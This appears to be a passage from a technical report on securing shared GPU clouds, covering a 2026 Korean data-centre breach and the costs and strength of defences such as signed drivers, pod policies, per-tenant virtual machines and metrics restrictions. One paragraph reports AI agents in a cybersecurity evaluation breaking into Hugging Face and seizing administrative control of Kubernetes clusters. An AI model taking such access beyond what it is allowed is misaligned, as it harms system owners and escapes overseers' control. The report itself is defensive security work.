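On 6 December 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud disclosed that someone had broken into its data centre in Gwangju and installed malicious software. It blamed a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. About 200 institutions and companies use the site, South Korea's National AI Data Center, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing* (Asia Business Daily) describes it as a shared resource for companies, research institutions and universities.

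The table combines a South Korean newspaper's account of the notice, *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), with the list of missing facts in *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (KBY Technologies, 2026). A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server.

| Stage | What NHN Cloud has reported | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An attacker used a GPU driver flaw to get into a container; the first attempt was at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November | The CVE number, the driver version and the privileges the attacker needed |
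| Spread | Malicious code was on some hypervisors | How the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors |
| Customers | Some virtual servers on those hypervisors had communicated with outside systems | How many customers the breach affected and what the virtual servers sent |
| Response | The company blocked addresses, isolated systems, installed patches and replaced credentials | Which patches it installed |

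NHN Cloud had found no leak of personal data by 7 December, but it was still investigating. It reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency and began notifying affected customers.

The first stage is puzzling because NHN Cloud says the attacker used a kernel driver flaw to get into a container. Such a flaw normally helps someone who can already run programs on a machine, for example by letting them out of a container. The attacker may already have had an account or a stolen password, or NHN Cloud may have simplified the order of events in its notice.

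The attacker's route to the hypervisors depends on how NHN Cloud had set up its machines. If the container ran directly on a server that also hosted virtual machines, a driver flaw could have given the attacker control of that server's kernel and, through it, the hypervisor. If the container ran inside a virtual machine, the attacker would have needed another step, such as a flaw in the virtual GPU software or a stolen credential. Two months earlier, NVIDIA had disclosed a flaw in its Linux vGPU manager, scored 9.9, but NHN Cloud has not named that flaw or any other.

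Some news reports are more definite. *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, describes an attacker who broke into the hypervisor from the container environment. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, which relays Chinese state television, doesn't mention the container and reports that the attacker used driver flaws to enter the hypervisor. Both rely on the same company notice, so they aren't independent evidence of the route. KBY Technologies cites another outlet, Cyber Press, which cautions that its source doesn't confirm that the attacker crossed an isolation boundary.

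There is little reason to doubt that the breach happened, since NHN Cloud reported it to the authorities and is telling its customers. The company's explanation is less certain, because it was published about a week after the first intrusion attempt, while the company was still investigating, and neither NVIDIA nor an outside investigator has publicly confirmed it.

NHN Cloud has blamed the breach on a GPU driver flaw and has not linked it to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. If the company is right, someone has used such a flaw to attack a cloud that many organisations share. The breach would not necessarily involve the GPU Operator, because a GPU server needs the driver however an administrator installs it.

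### Official records of exploitation

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In November 2026, it included a flaw in GPUStack, an open-source program, separate from the GPU Operator, that manages GPUs and runs AI models on them. According to Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026), the flaw can make anyone an administrator when a reverse proxy, which forwards web requests, runs on the same machine. Suriq advises users to update GPUStack, revoke any API keys they don't recognise and replace their cloud credentials.

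The GPUStack flaw shows that attackers are interested in GPU management software, but it is easier to reach than most flaws in NVIDIA's agents. An attacker can send requests to a badly protected web service from anywhere, and anyone monitoring the network may see the requests. Exploiting the toolkit or the kernel driver usually requires a container on the node.

The available official evidence on NVIDIA's flaws is older and weaker. In its labels, CISA recorded no known exploitation of NVIDIAScape, the kernel driver flaw CVE-2026-24187 or, as OpenCVE shows, the exporter's profiling flaw. CISA assigned these labels within days of each disclosure, before attackers had had much time, so they don't show whether any of the flaws has since been added to the catalogue.

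The NHN Cloud breach can't lead to a catalogue entry yet either, because CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number and NHN Cloud has not given one. An administrator who patches only what is in the catalogue would therefore get no instruction about the NVIDIA driver that NHN Cloud has already blamed for the breach.

Attackers can also take over a cluster without exploiting any GPU software. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face through a service that processes datasets, and later gained administrative control of several Kubernetes clusters. Nanos and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no policy on those clusters to reject privileged pods or pods with hostPath mounts. The agents' exact route is not public, but an attacker who can create such pods already has the same kind of host access as the GPU Operator's most powerful operands.

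Public cases almost certainly undercount attacks. A provider has to notice an intrusion before it can report one, and it may lose customers if it does. SemiAnalysis wrote that in an earlier test it could see other machines on a provider's network. The provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence because it might damage the brand. The provider's engineers had already fixed the fault.

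## Defences and what each one costs

NVIDIA has released a fix for every toolkit flaw described above, so prompt updates are the most direct defence. Nanos and colleagues advise GPU clouds to join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which tells members about flaws before the public learns of them. They also suggest this head start may be losing value, because several people can use the same new AI model to find the same bug at about the same time. Updates don't reduce the agents' privileges, and driver updates often have to wait for tenants' jobs. Other defences limit what an attacker can do with an unpatched flaw.

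### Drivers in the node image

Administrators can install NVIDIA's kernel driver in each node's operating system image and disable the driver container. RKE2 supports both preinstalled and containerised drivers. Disabling the container removes the driver pod, so nobody can enter it with `kubectl exec` or use it to run a malicious driver image from a registry.

A built-in driver still runs in the host's kernel, so it does nothing against CVE-2026-24187 or GPUBreach. It doesn't protect the ClusterPolicy either. An attacker who can edit that object could re-enable the driver container or change the image of another privileged operand, such as the toolkit.

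Building the driver into the node image makes updates slower. With the driver container, an administrator changes a version number and the Operator's controller updates the nodes. With a built-in driver, someone has to build and test a new image, then reboot or reinstall every node. That is little extra work for a team that already replaces its nodes often. A team with a fixed set of physical servers may patch the driver less often, and on a shared node that risk would outweigh the benefit of removing the driver pod, because every tenant can reach the kernel driver but few people can reach the pod.

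### Precompiled and signed modules

A conventional driver container downloads a compiler, kernel headers and other packages, then builds the kernel modules on the node. NVIDIA's *Precompiled Driver Containers* describes images that already contain modules for one kernel version. These images don't need internet access for those packages, so administrators can restrict the driver pod's outgoing traffic. This removes one way for a tampered package to reach the kernel, but doesn't protect against a tampered image.

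On a machine with Secure Boot, which verifies the software that starts the machine, Linux normally loads only kernel modules signed with a trusted key, so an attacker inside the driver pod could not simply load their own. Red Hat compiles and signs NVIDIA's open-source modules for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, and according to NVIDIA they install without the extra key that the older precompiled driver needs. NVIDIA's *Installing Precompiled and Canonical Signed Drivers on Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04*, which covers much older drivers, requires modules signed by Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, on nodes with Secure Boot.

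Google's managed Kubernetes service has a policy that accepts only kernel modules signed by Google. Google Cloud's *Configure secure kernel module loading* describes it as a way to load a driver on an ordinary node without the "less restrictive GPU image type". Google's GPU nodes therefore seem to have looser rules by default than its other nodes.

A signature proves who built a module but doesn't guarantee that the module is safe. Quarkslab's exploit used flaws in the same open-source modules that Red Hat now signs. An attacker with root access might also load an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the signer has revoked it. Such an attacker can also read other tenants' memory without loading any module.

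Precompiled driver images restrict what administrators can run. NVIDIA builds them only for x86 processors, listed operating systems and five kernel variants, and supports them only for its newest long-term driver branch. They don't support virtual GPUs or GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly between storage and GPUs. An administrator who updates a node's kernel before NVIDIA publishes a matching image could leave the node without a working GPU. The administrator can instead delay the update or build an image, for which NVIDIA offers limited support.

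### Fewer operands and hooks

A cluster that never changes its MIG partitions can run without the MIG manager, which removes one pod that mounts the host's file system. The validator has similar access but is harder to remove, because other operands wait for its status files. Administrators who follow NVIDIA's instructions for changing the device injection method on CRI-O nodes turn the validator off only temporarily.

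Switching off hooks would have prevented more of the known attacks. All three node-takeover flaws in the toolkit came from CUDA Forward Compatibility, and an administrator who had disabled its `enable-cuda-compat` hook was safe from NVIDIAScape before the fix existed. Without the hook, containers that carry a newer CUDA version than the node's driver supports may fail, but a provider that keeps its drivers current has few such containers.

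### Device injection through CDI and NRI

In the older method, NVIDIA's runtime reads an environment variable to decide which GPUs to give a container. With the Container Device Interface (CDI), the device plugin can give Kubernetes the full name of each device, and Kubernetes passes it to the container runtime in a dedicated field. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-4009* describes this as a more secure way to forward the names. According to Kubernetes, in clusters that use Dynamic Resource Allocation, NVIDIA's plugin writes the CDI description after Kubernetes has checked the claim and chosen a node.

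The GPU Operator has used CDI by default since version 25.10.0. CDI protected containers from CVE-2024-0132 but not from NVIDIAScape, because CDI still relies on hooks. CDI has also stopped GPU pods from starting. Broadcom's *Failed to create containerd container* describes this failure with version 25.10.1 of the Operator on the company's private cloud platform. The workaround is to disable CDI, which returns the node to the older code.

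The optional NRI plugin would have avoided the toolkit bug that made containerd lose some of its settings, and it limits which namespaces can request all of a node's GPUs. But NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* explains that a pod in any namespace can request one GPU by putting the GPU's UUID in an annotation.

NVIDIA's example pod doesn't request a GPU from Kubernetes, so the plugin may not check whether another tenant already holds the GPU the pod names. The DCGM exporter publishes every GPU's UUID, often next to the name of the pod using it. A tenant who could read the metrics might therefore look up a neighbour's GPU, attach to it and try the laboratory attacks that need a shared GPU. Nobody has published a test of this. Administrators who enable the plugin should have a policy that rejects the annotation in tenants' namespaces.

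Clusters without the plugin need a similar rule for the `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` variable. A rule against the `nvidia` runtime class would be simpler to write, but many older workloads still name that class and would fail to start. The plugin is also immature, since containerd has not yet made a general release of NRI and RKE2 labels the feature experimental.

User namespaces, which map a container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, would be a stronger defence. The toolkit's hook would then run as the ordinary user, so a library loaded through NVIDIAScape would probably have had only that user's rights. But running as that user also stops the hook from reading the container's description, so GPU pods in Kubernetes still can't use user namespaces. NVIDIA fixed a version of this problem for Podman, another container tool, in release 26.7.1. The fix needs crun runtime 1.27 or later,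 which gives the hook the location of the container's files.

### The Operator's namespace and privileged pods

Closing the Operator's namespace to everyone but administrators, as NVIDIA advises, protects the driver pod, the operands' tokens and their ConfigMaps. Administrators also have to restrict access to the ClusterPolicy, NVIDIADriver and Node objects. None of these restrictions would have stopped the toolkit or driver exploits, which start in a tenant's own container.

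The drawback is mainly inconvenience. For example, the ConfigMap that selects the exporter's metrics must be in the Operator's namespace, so a monitoring team that wants another metric has to ask an administrator.

Pod Security Admission in Kubernetes enforces the three Pod Security Standards. An administrator labels each tenant's namespace with a level, and Kubernetes rejects pods that exceed it. The Baseline level stops a user who can create pods from taking over the node by creating a privileged one. This protection depends on tenants being unable to edit the label, which they may be able to do if they manage their own namespaces.

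Hugging Face had no such policy on the clusters that OpenAI's agents broke into. The agents already had administrative control, so they could have deleted one, but that would have been an extra step that someone might have noticed.

The GPU agents can't meet the Baseline level of the Kubernetes Pod Security Standards. Even the DCGM exporter, which has much less access than the driver container, mounts a host directory, and Baseline forbids that. Iron Bank's attempt to run the Operator's images as an ordinary user failed with permission errors. The usual solution is to exempt the whole namespace from Baseline, but anyone who can create a pod there can then become root on a GPU node.

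Policy engines such as Kyverno and Gatekeeper allow narrower exemptions. An administrator could permit privileged pods only if they use particular service accounts and approved image digests. This would block a replaced driver image even if the attacker had changed the ClusterPolicy. But someone has to update the list of digests for each release, and a mistake could stop the driver pods and take the GPUs out of service.

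Strict policies also break some legitimate GPU programs. CUDA IPC lets two processes share GPU memory without copying it. *Kubernetes CUDA IPC* (harche, 2025) tested which permissions CUDA IPC needs by switching them on and off in real pods. Sharing between pods failed without `hostPID`, because the receiving process has to see the sending process. It did not need `hostIPC` when the programs exchanged their memory handles through files. Developers may be able to avoid `hostPID` by putting both containers in one pod with a shared process list, but would then have to schedule and restart them together.

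Monitoring products cause the same problem. A cluster that follows Splunk's advice to install a separate exporter with `hostPID` needs another exemption.

Neither policy protects the toolkit. NVIDIAScape needs no host settings in the pod spec, so an image carrying the exploit could probably run even in a pod that meets the Restricted level. An administrator can limit which registries tenants use, but many GPU clouds sell the ability to run any image.

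### A virtual machine for each tenant

Nanos and colleagues found that platforms that separate workloads only with containers are much less secure than those that run every container in a virtual machine. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine with its own GPU driver, an attacker who exploits the toolkit or the driver gains control only of a machine they already rent. The last step of GPUBreach would also lose most of its value, because the driver it exploits would be the attacker's own.

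Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own small virtual machine. The GPU Operator supports it through passthrough, in which the host hands a whole GPU to the virtual machine. The Operator's VFIO Manager binds the GPU to `vfio-pci`, a Linux driver that makes the device available to the virtual machine. NVIDIA requires administrators to remove any NVIDIA driver from the host first.

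The table compares a node for ordinary containers with a node for confidential containers, using the component lists from NVIDIA.

| Component | Ordinary containers | Confidential containers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA kernel driver | Host | Guest |
| Container Toolkit | Host | Not on the host |
| DCGM and DCGM exporter | Host | Not on the host |
| MIG manager | Host | Not on the host |
| GPU Feature Discovery | Host | Not on the host |
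| Device plugin | Host | Host, in a version for passthrough |
| VFIO Manager | Absent | Host |
| Confidential Computing Manager | Absent | Host |
| Node Feature Discovery | Host | Host |

The host still runs powerful agents, since binding a GPU to a different driver means writing to the host's `/sys` directory. But tenants' programs send requests to the kernel driver, not to these agents. To reach the host, an attacker inside the guest would need a flaw in the hypervisor or in the hardware that separates the GPU's memory access from the host's.

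Passthrough should also ease the problem of late driver updates. The driver is part of the guest, so new virtual machines can start with a patched version while old ones keep running. An outdated driver then mainly puts the tenant using it at risk.

Passthrough limits how the provider can share and monitor GPUs. It assigns whole GPUs, so small tenants can't share one, and a node labelled for passthrough can't run ordinary GPU containers. DCGM can't read GPU metrics from the host because the host has no NVIDIA driver. The exporter can connect over VSOCK to a DCGM host engine inside a guest, but a tenant with root access in that guest could falsify the readings.

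Some alternatives allow more sharing. Since version 26.7.0, the Operator can run ordinary GPU containers on the same node as virtual machines from KubeVirt, another Kubernetes add-on. But running containers puts the driver and its agents back on the host, so an attacker who escapes from a container could attack the virtual machines from outside. Virtual GPUs let several virtual machines share a card, but Cozystack's instructions show a privileged manager pod on the host, and the flaw that scored 9.9 in September 2026 was in that software. gVisor is a lighter sandbox, but CVE-2024-0132 could expose host files even with gVisor in place.

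A virtual machine helps only if tenants don't share it. Nanos and colleagues also criticise relying on a virtual machine as the only barrier on shared hardware, although they consider this less serious than relying on containers.

Large AI companies often avoid sharing servers by renting whole ones. This wastes capacity when a tenant needs only one or two GPUs, and it can also put other tenants at risk. Many GPU servers have a BlueField network card with a small built-in computer that keeps tenants' networks separate. In the card's default mode, someone with root access on the server can reach that computer, and a tenant who rents the whole server usually has root. Nanos and colleagues found the connection open on at least one host. Changes to the card's software remain after the provider reinstalls the server, so they could affect the next tenant. To prevent this, providers have to use the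 card's restricted mode and reinstall its software between customers.

### Confidential computing

An administrator or a compromised agent on the host can read the memory of a tenant's ordinary virtual machine. Confidential computing encrypts that memory using features of AMD and Intel processors, and extends the protection to the GPU. The tenant's server can use remote attestation to verify the hardware and software before it releases a decryption key. The virtual machine also enforces its own policy on commands from the host, and can block a malicious `kubectl exec`.

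NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of this design for Kubernetes to May 2026. An attacker who took over a GPU Operator agent on such a node should not be able to read model weights from the guest's memory, but could still shut the guest down, since confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability. NVIDIA also warns that the host can tamper with ordinary environment variables, ConfigMaps and storage mounts, and that most physical attacks are out of scope.

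Researchers have repeatedly broken processors' protected modes with side channels and induced hardware faults, and have also attacked NVIDIA's version (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*).

The restrictions are severe for a provider that wants to share hardware:

- Every GPU on the node must be in confidential mode, and MIG and virtual GPUs don't work in that mode.
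- A virtual machine can have one GPU or all the GPUs on the node, with nothing in between, and some models support only one.
- GPUs can't exchange data directly over PCIe.
- The software must run on a physical server, so a provider can't install it inside a rented virtual machine.
- Production use requires a paid licence.

Changing a node's mode resets its GPUs. The Confidential Computing Manager evicts the other operands first but leaves tenants' programs running, so an administrator has to clear those separately.

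These drawbacks are reasonable for a company that puts its model on a server it doesn't control. Tenants who trust the provider but not each other can use the ordinary Kata runtime, which runs each pod in its own virtual machine without the confidential mode.

### Access to exported metrics

The exporter can require encryption and a password. With a password, the attacks on the profiling endpoints would have needed valid credentials, and the strangers in Lava's scans could not have read the metrics. Encryption alone would not have kept them out, because anyone can open an encrypted page.

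Encryption and passwords are both off by default in the exporter's Helm chart, as Chainguard's copy shows. The chart can also require each reader to present a certificate, but only the `RequireAndVerifyClientCert` setting really enforces this. Administrators then have to renew certificates and give Prometheus its credentials. NVIDIA's list of exporter options in the ClusterPolicy doesn't include encryption or passwords, so administrators who want them may have to install the exporter separately.

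A Kubernetes network policy is easier to add. It can allow only Prometheus to connect to port 9400, which keeps tenants' pods from reading the metrics or flooding the exporter. The policy works only if the cluster's network software enforces it, and many implementations don't apply policies to pods on the host's network, which is a good reason to leave the exporter's `hostNetwork` option off. Where DCGM runs separately on the same node, administrators can connect the exporter to it through a local Unix socket instead of opening a network port.

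Removing labels or metrics limits the damage if someone gets access to the exporter's data. An administrator can leave out pod names, hostnames and optional pod labels, but removing them only in Prometheus is less effective, since they remain on the exporter's page. The administrator can also export fewer metrics. Dropping the profiling metrics lets the exporter run without root or `SYS_ADMIN`, but engineers lose tensor core activity and other figures that show whether an expensive GPU is doing useful work.

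Labels also let a provider separate tenants in the database. At the provider where the testers' Prometheus key could read every tenant's data, only the dashboard filtered results by tenant. A safer design puts a proxy in front of Prometheus to add the tenant's namespace to every query, or gives each tenant a separate database. Either way, the credentials must limit what the tenant can read. The proxy depends on the `namespace` label, so a provider that uses one has to keep the label and restrict access to the exporter.

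Filtering can fail when tenants share a GPU by time-slicing, because a tenant's own line may show the whole GPU's utilization.

### Can a provider block NVML?

In its reply to Chaudhuri and colleagues, NVIDIA advised turning telemetry off in sensitive settings. Protecting the exporter does only part of this, because a tenant can still read power draw through NVML many times a second from its own container.

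A provider could remove the NVML library from the container, but this would disable `nvidia-smi` and tools that measure energy use. It would also break many training jobs, because most of them move data between GPUs with NCCL, an NVIDIA library that calls NVML to detect how the GPUs are connected. A tenant could still put a copy of NVML in the image.

The provider can't remove the device files that CUDA needs, and a seccomp filter can't reliably tell power readings from other requests to the driver. NVIDIA would probably have to restrict access to power readings in the driver. It did this in 2019 for the NVLink counters and other profiling data, but no equivalent option for power readings appears in the research or documentation discussed here.

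For now, the practical defence is to give each tenant a whole GPU, so that NVML in the tenant's container or virtual machine shows only that tenant's power draw. As with passthrough, small jobs then can't share a card. Giving each tenant a whole GPU also doesn't stop Song and colleagues' attack, which timed access to main memory from a different GPU.

Slowing counter readings may not help much, because the spy in Zhang and colleagues' NVLink experiment did better with its own timings than with slowed counters.

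### The case for telemetry

Operators collect GPU metrics partly because a rising error count or temperature can reveal a failing GPU before it ruins a long training run. Utilization figures also show which GPUs are idle, and unexpected activity may reveal a cryptocurrency miner. Some uses don't require all the labels. A provider can bill by the hour from Kubernetes' own allocation records, but it needs pod names in the metrics to work out whose program caused an error.

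Defenders can also use GPU signals to detect attacks. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records performance counters while a trusted program runs, divides the recording into short segments and compares later runs with it. Markers in the program show where each segment begins and ends. The paper tests the method on a V100 and an RTX 4060 against memory overflows, hijacked GPU code, Rowhammer and attempts to slow the victim down. In the best cases, under controlled conditions, it caught every attack without a false alarm.

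A provider can't turn this monitoring on for all its tenants. NVIDIA's profiling interface can observe only work in the same GPU context as the profiler, so each tenant would have to build the monitoring into its own programs. The monitoring also needs performance counters that administrators often disable because they leak information. Almusaddar and colleagues propose a hardware version that checks the counters inside the GPU, with an average slowdown of 4.6%. Defenders could then use the counters without giving software access to them, but GPU makers would have to build the hardware.

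Some researchers want more telemetry so that governments or cloud providers can check how customers use powerful GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector is one example. Monfared and colleagues argue that existing readings aren't trustworthy enough, because someone with root access to the host can reset, forge or suppress them. They propose sending the GPU timed puzzles, since late answers may mean it is busy with something else. The puzzles use power and computing time, and they measure contention, which an attacker can measure too.

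Monfared and colleagues accept that monitoring must not reveal customers' model designs, training data or application logic. This goal is compatible with protecting tenants from each other. A provider can collect detailed readings every second and withhold them from other tenants, as long as tenants don't share a GPU on which NVML reveals the same information. However, collecting these readings makes the provider's database a more valuable target.

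### Tested and untested defences

There are few public tests of these defences against deliberate attack. Nanos and colleagues escaped from containers into a virtual machine but did not try to break out of it, so their tests support the layered design without measuring its strength. NVIDIA has validated its confidential containers for production, but that is not the same as a published independent attack. The evidence is better for some of the drawbacks, because users have tried running the operands without root and sharing GPU memory without `hostPID`, and both attempts failed.

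In the table, "contains" means that the attack can still succeed but reaches only the tenant's own virtual machine.

| Defence | Toolkit flaws | Kernel driver flaws | Cluster configuration | Metrics and side channels | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the node image | No | No | Partly | No | Reasoning |
| Signed modules | No | No | Partly | No | Reasoning |
| Disabling the compatibility hook | Stops NVIDIAScape | No | No | No | NVIDIA's workaround for a known exploit |
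| CDI | Stops some | No | No | No | Known flaws, with mixed results |
| Closed namespace and restricted objects | No | No | Yes | No | Reasoning |
| Pod Security Admission for tenants | No | No | Partly | No | Reasoning; users have tested some of the costs |
| Virtual machine per tenant, with passthrough | Contains | Contains | No | Stops NVML readings of other tenants | Partly tested |
| Confidential computing | Contains | Contains | Partly | Stops NVML readings of other tenants | NVIDIA's validation; researchers have broken similar protections |
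| Password and network policy for the exporter | No | No | No | Stops direct access to the exporter | Reasoning |
| Tenant filtering in the database | No | No | No | Protects stored metrics | Testers bypassed dashboard-only filtering |
| Whole GPU per tenant | No | No | No | Stops NVML readings; some timing attacks remain | Laboratory experiments |
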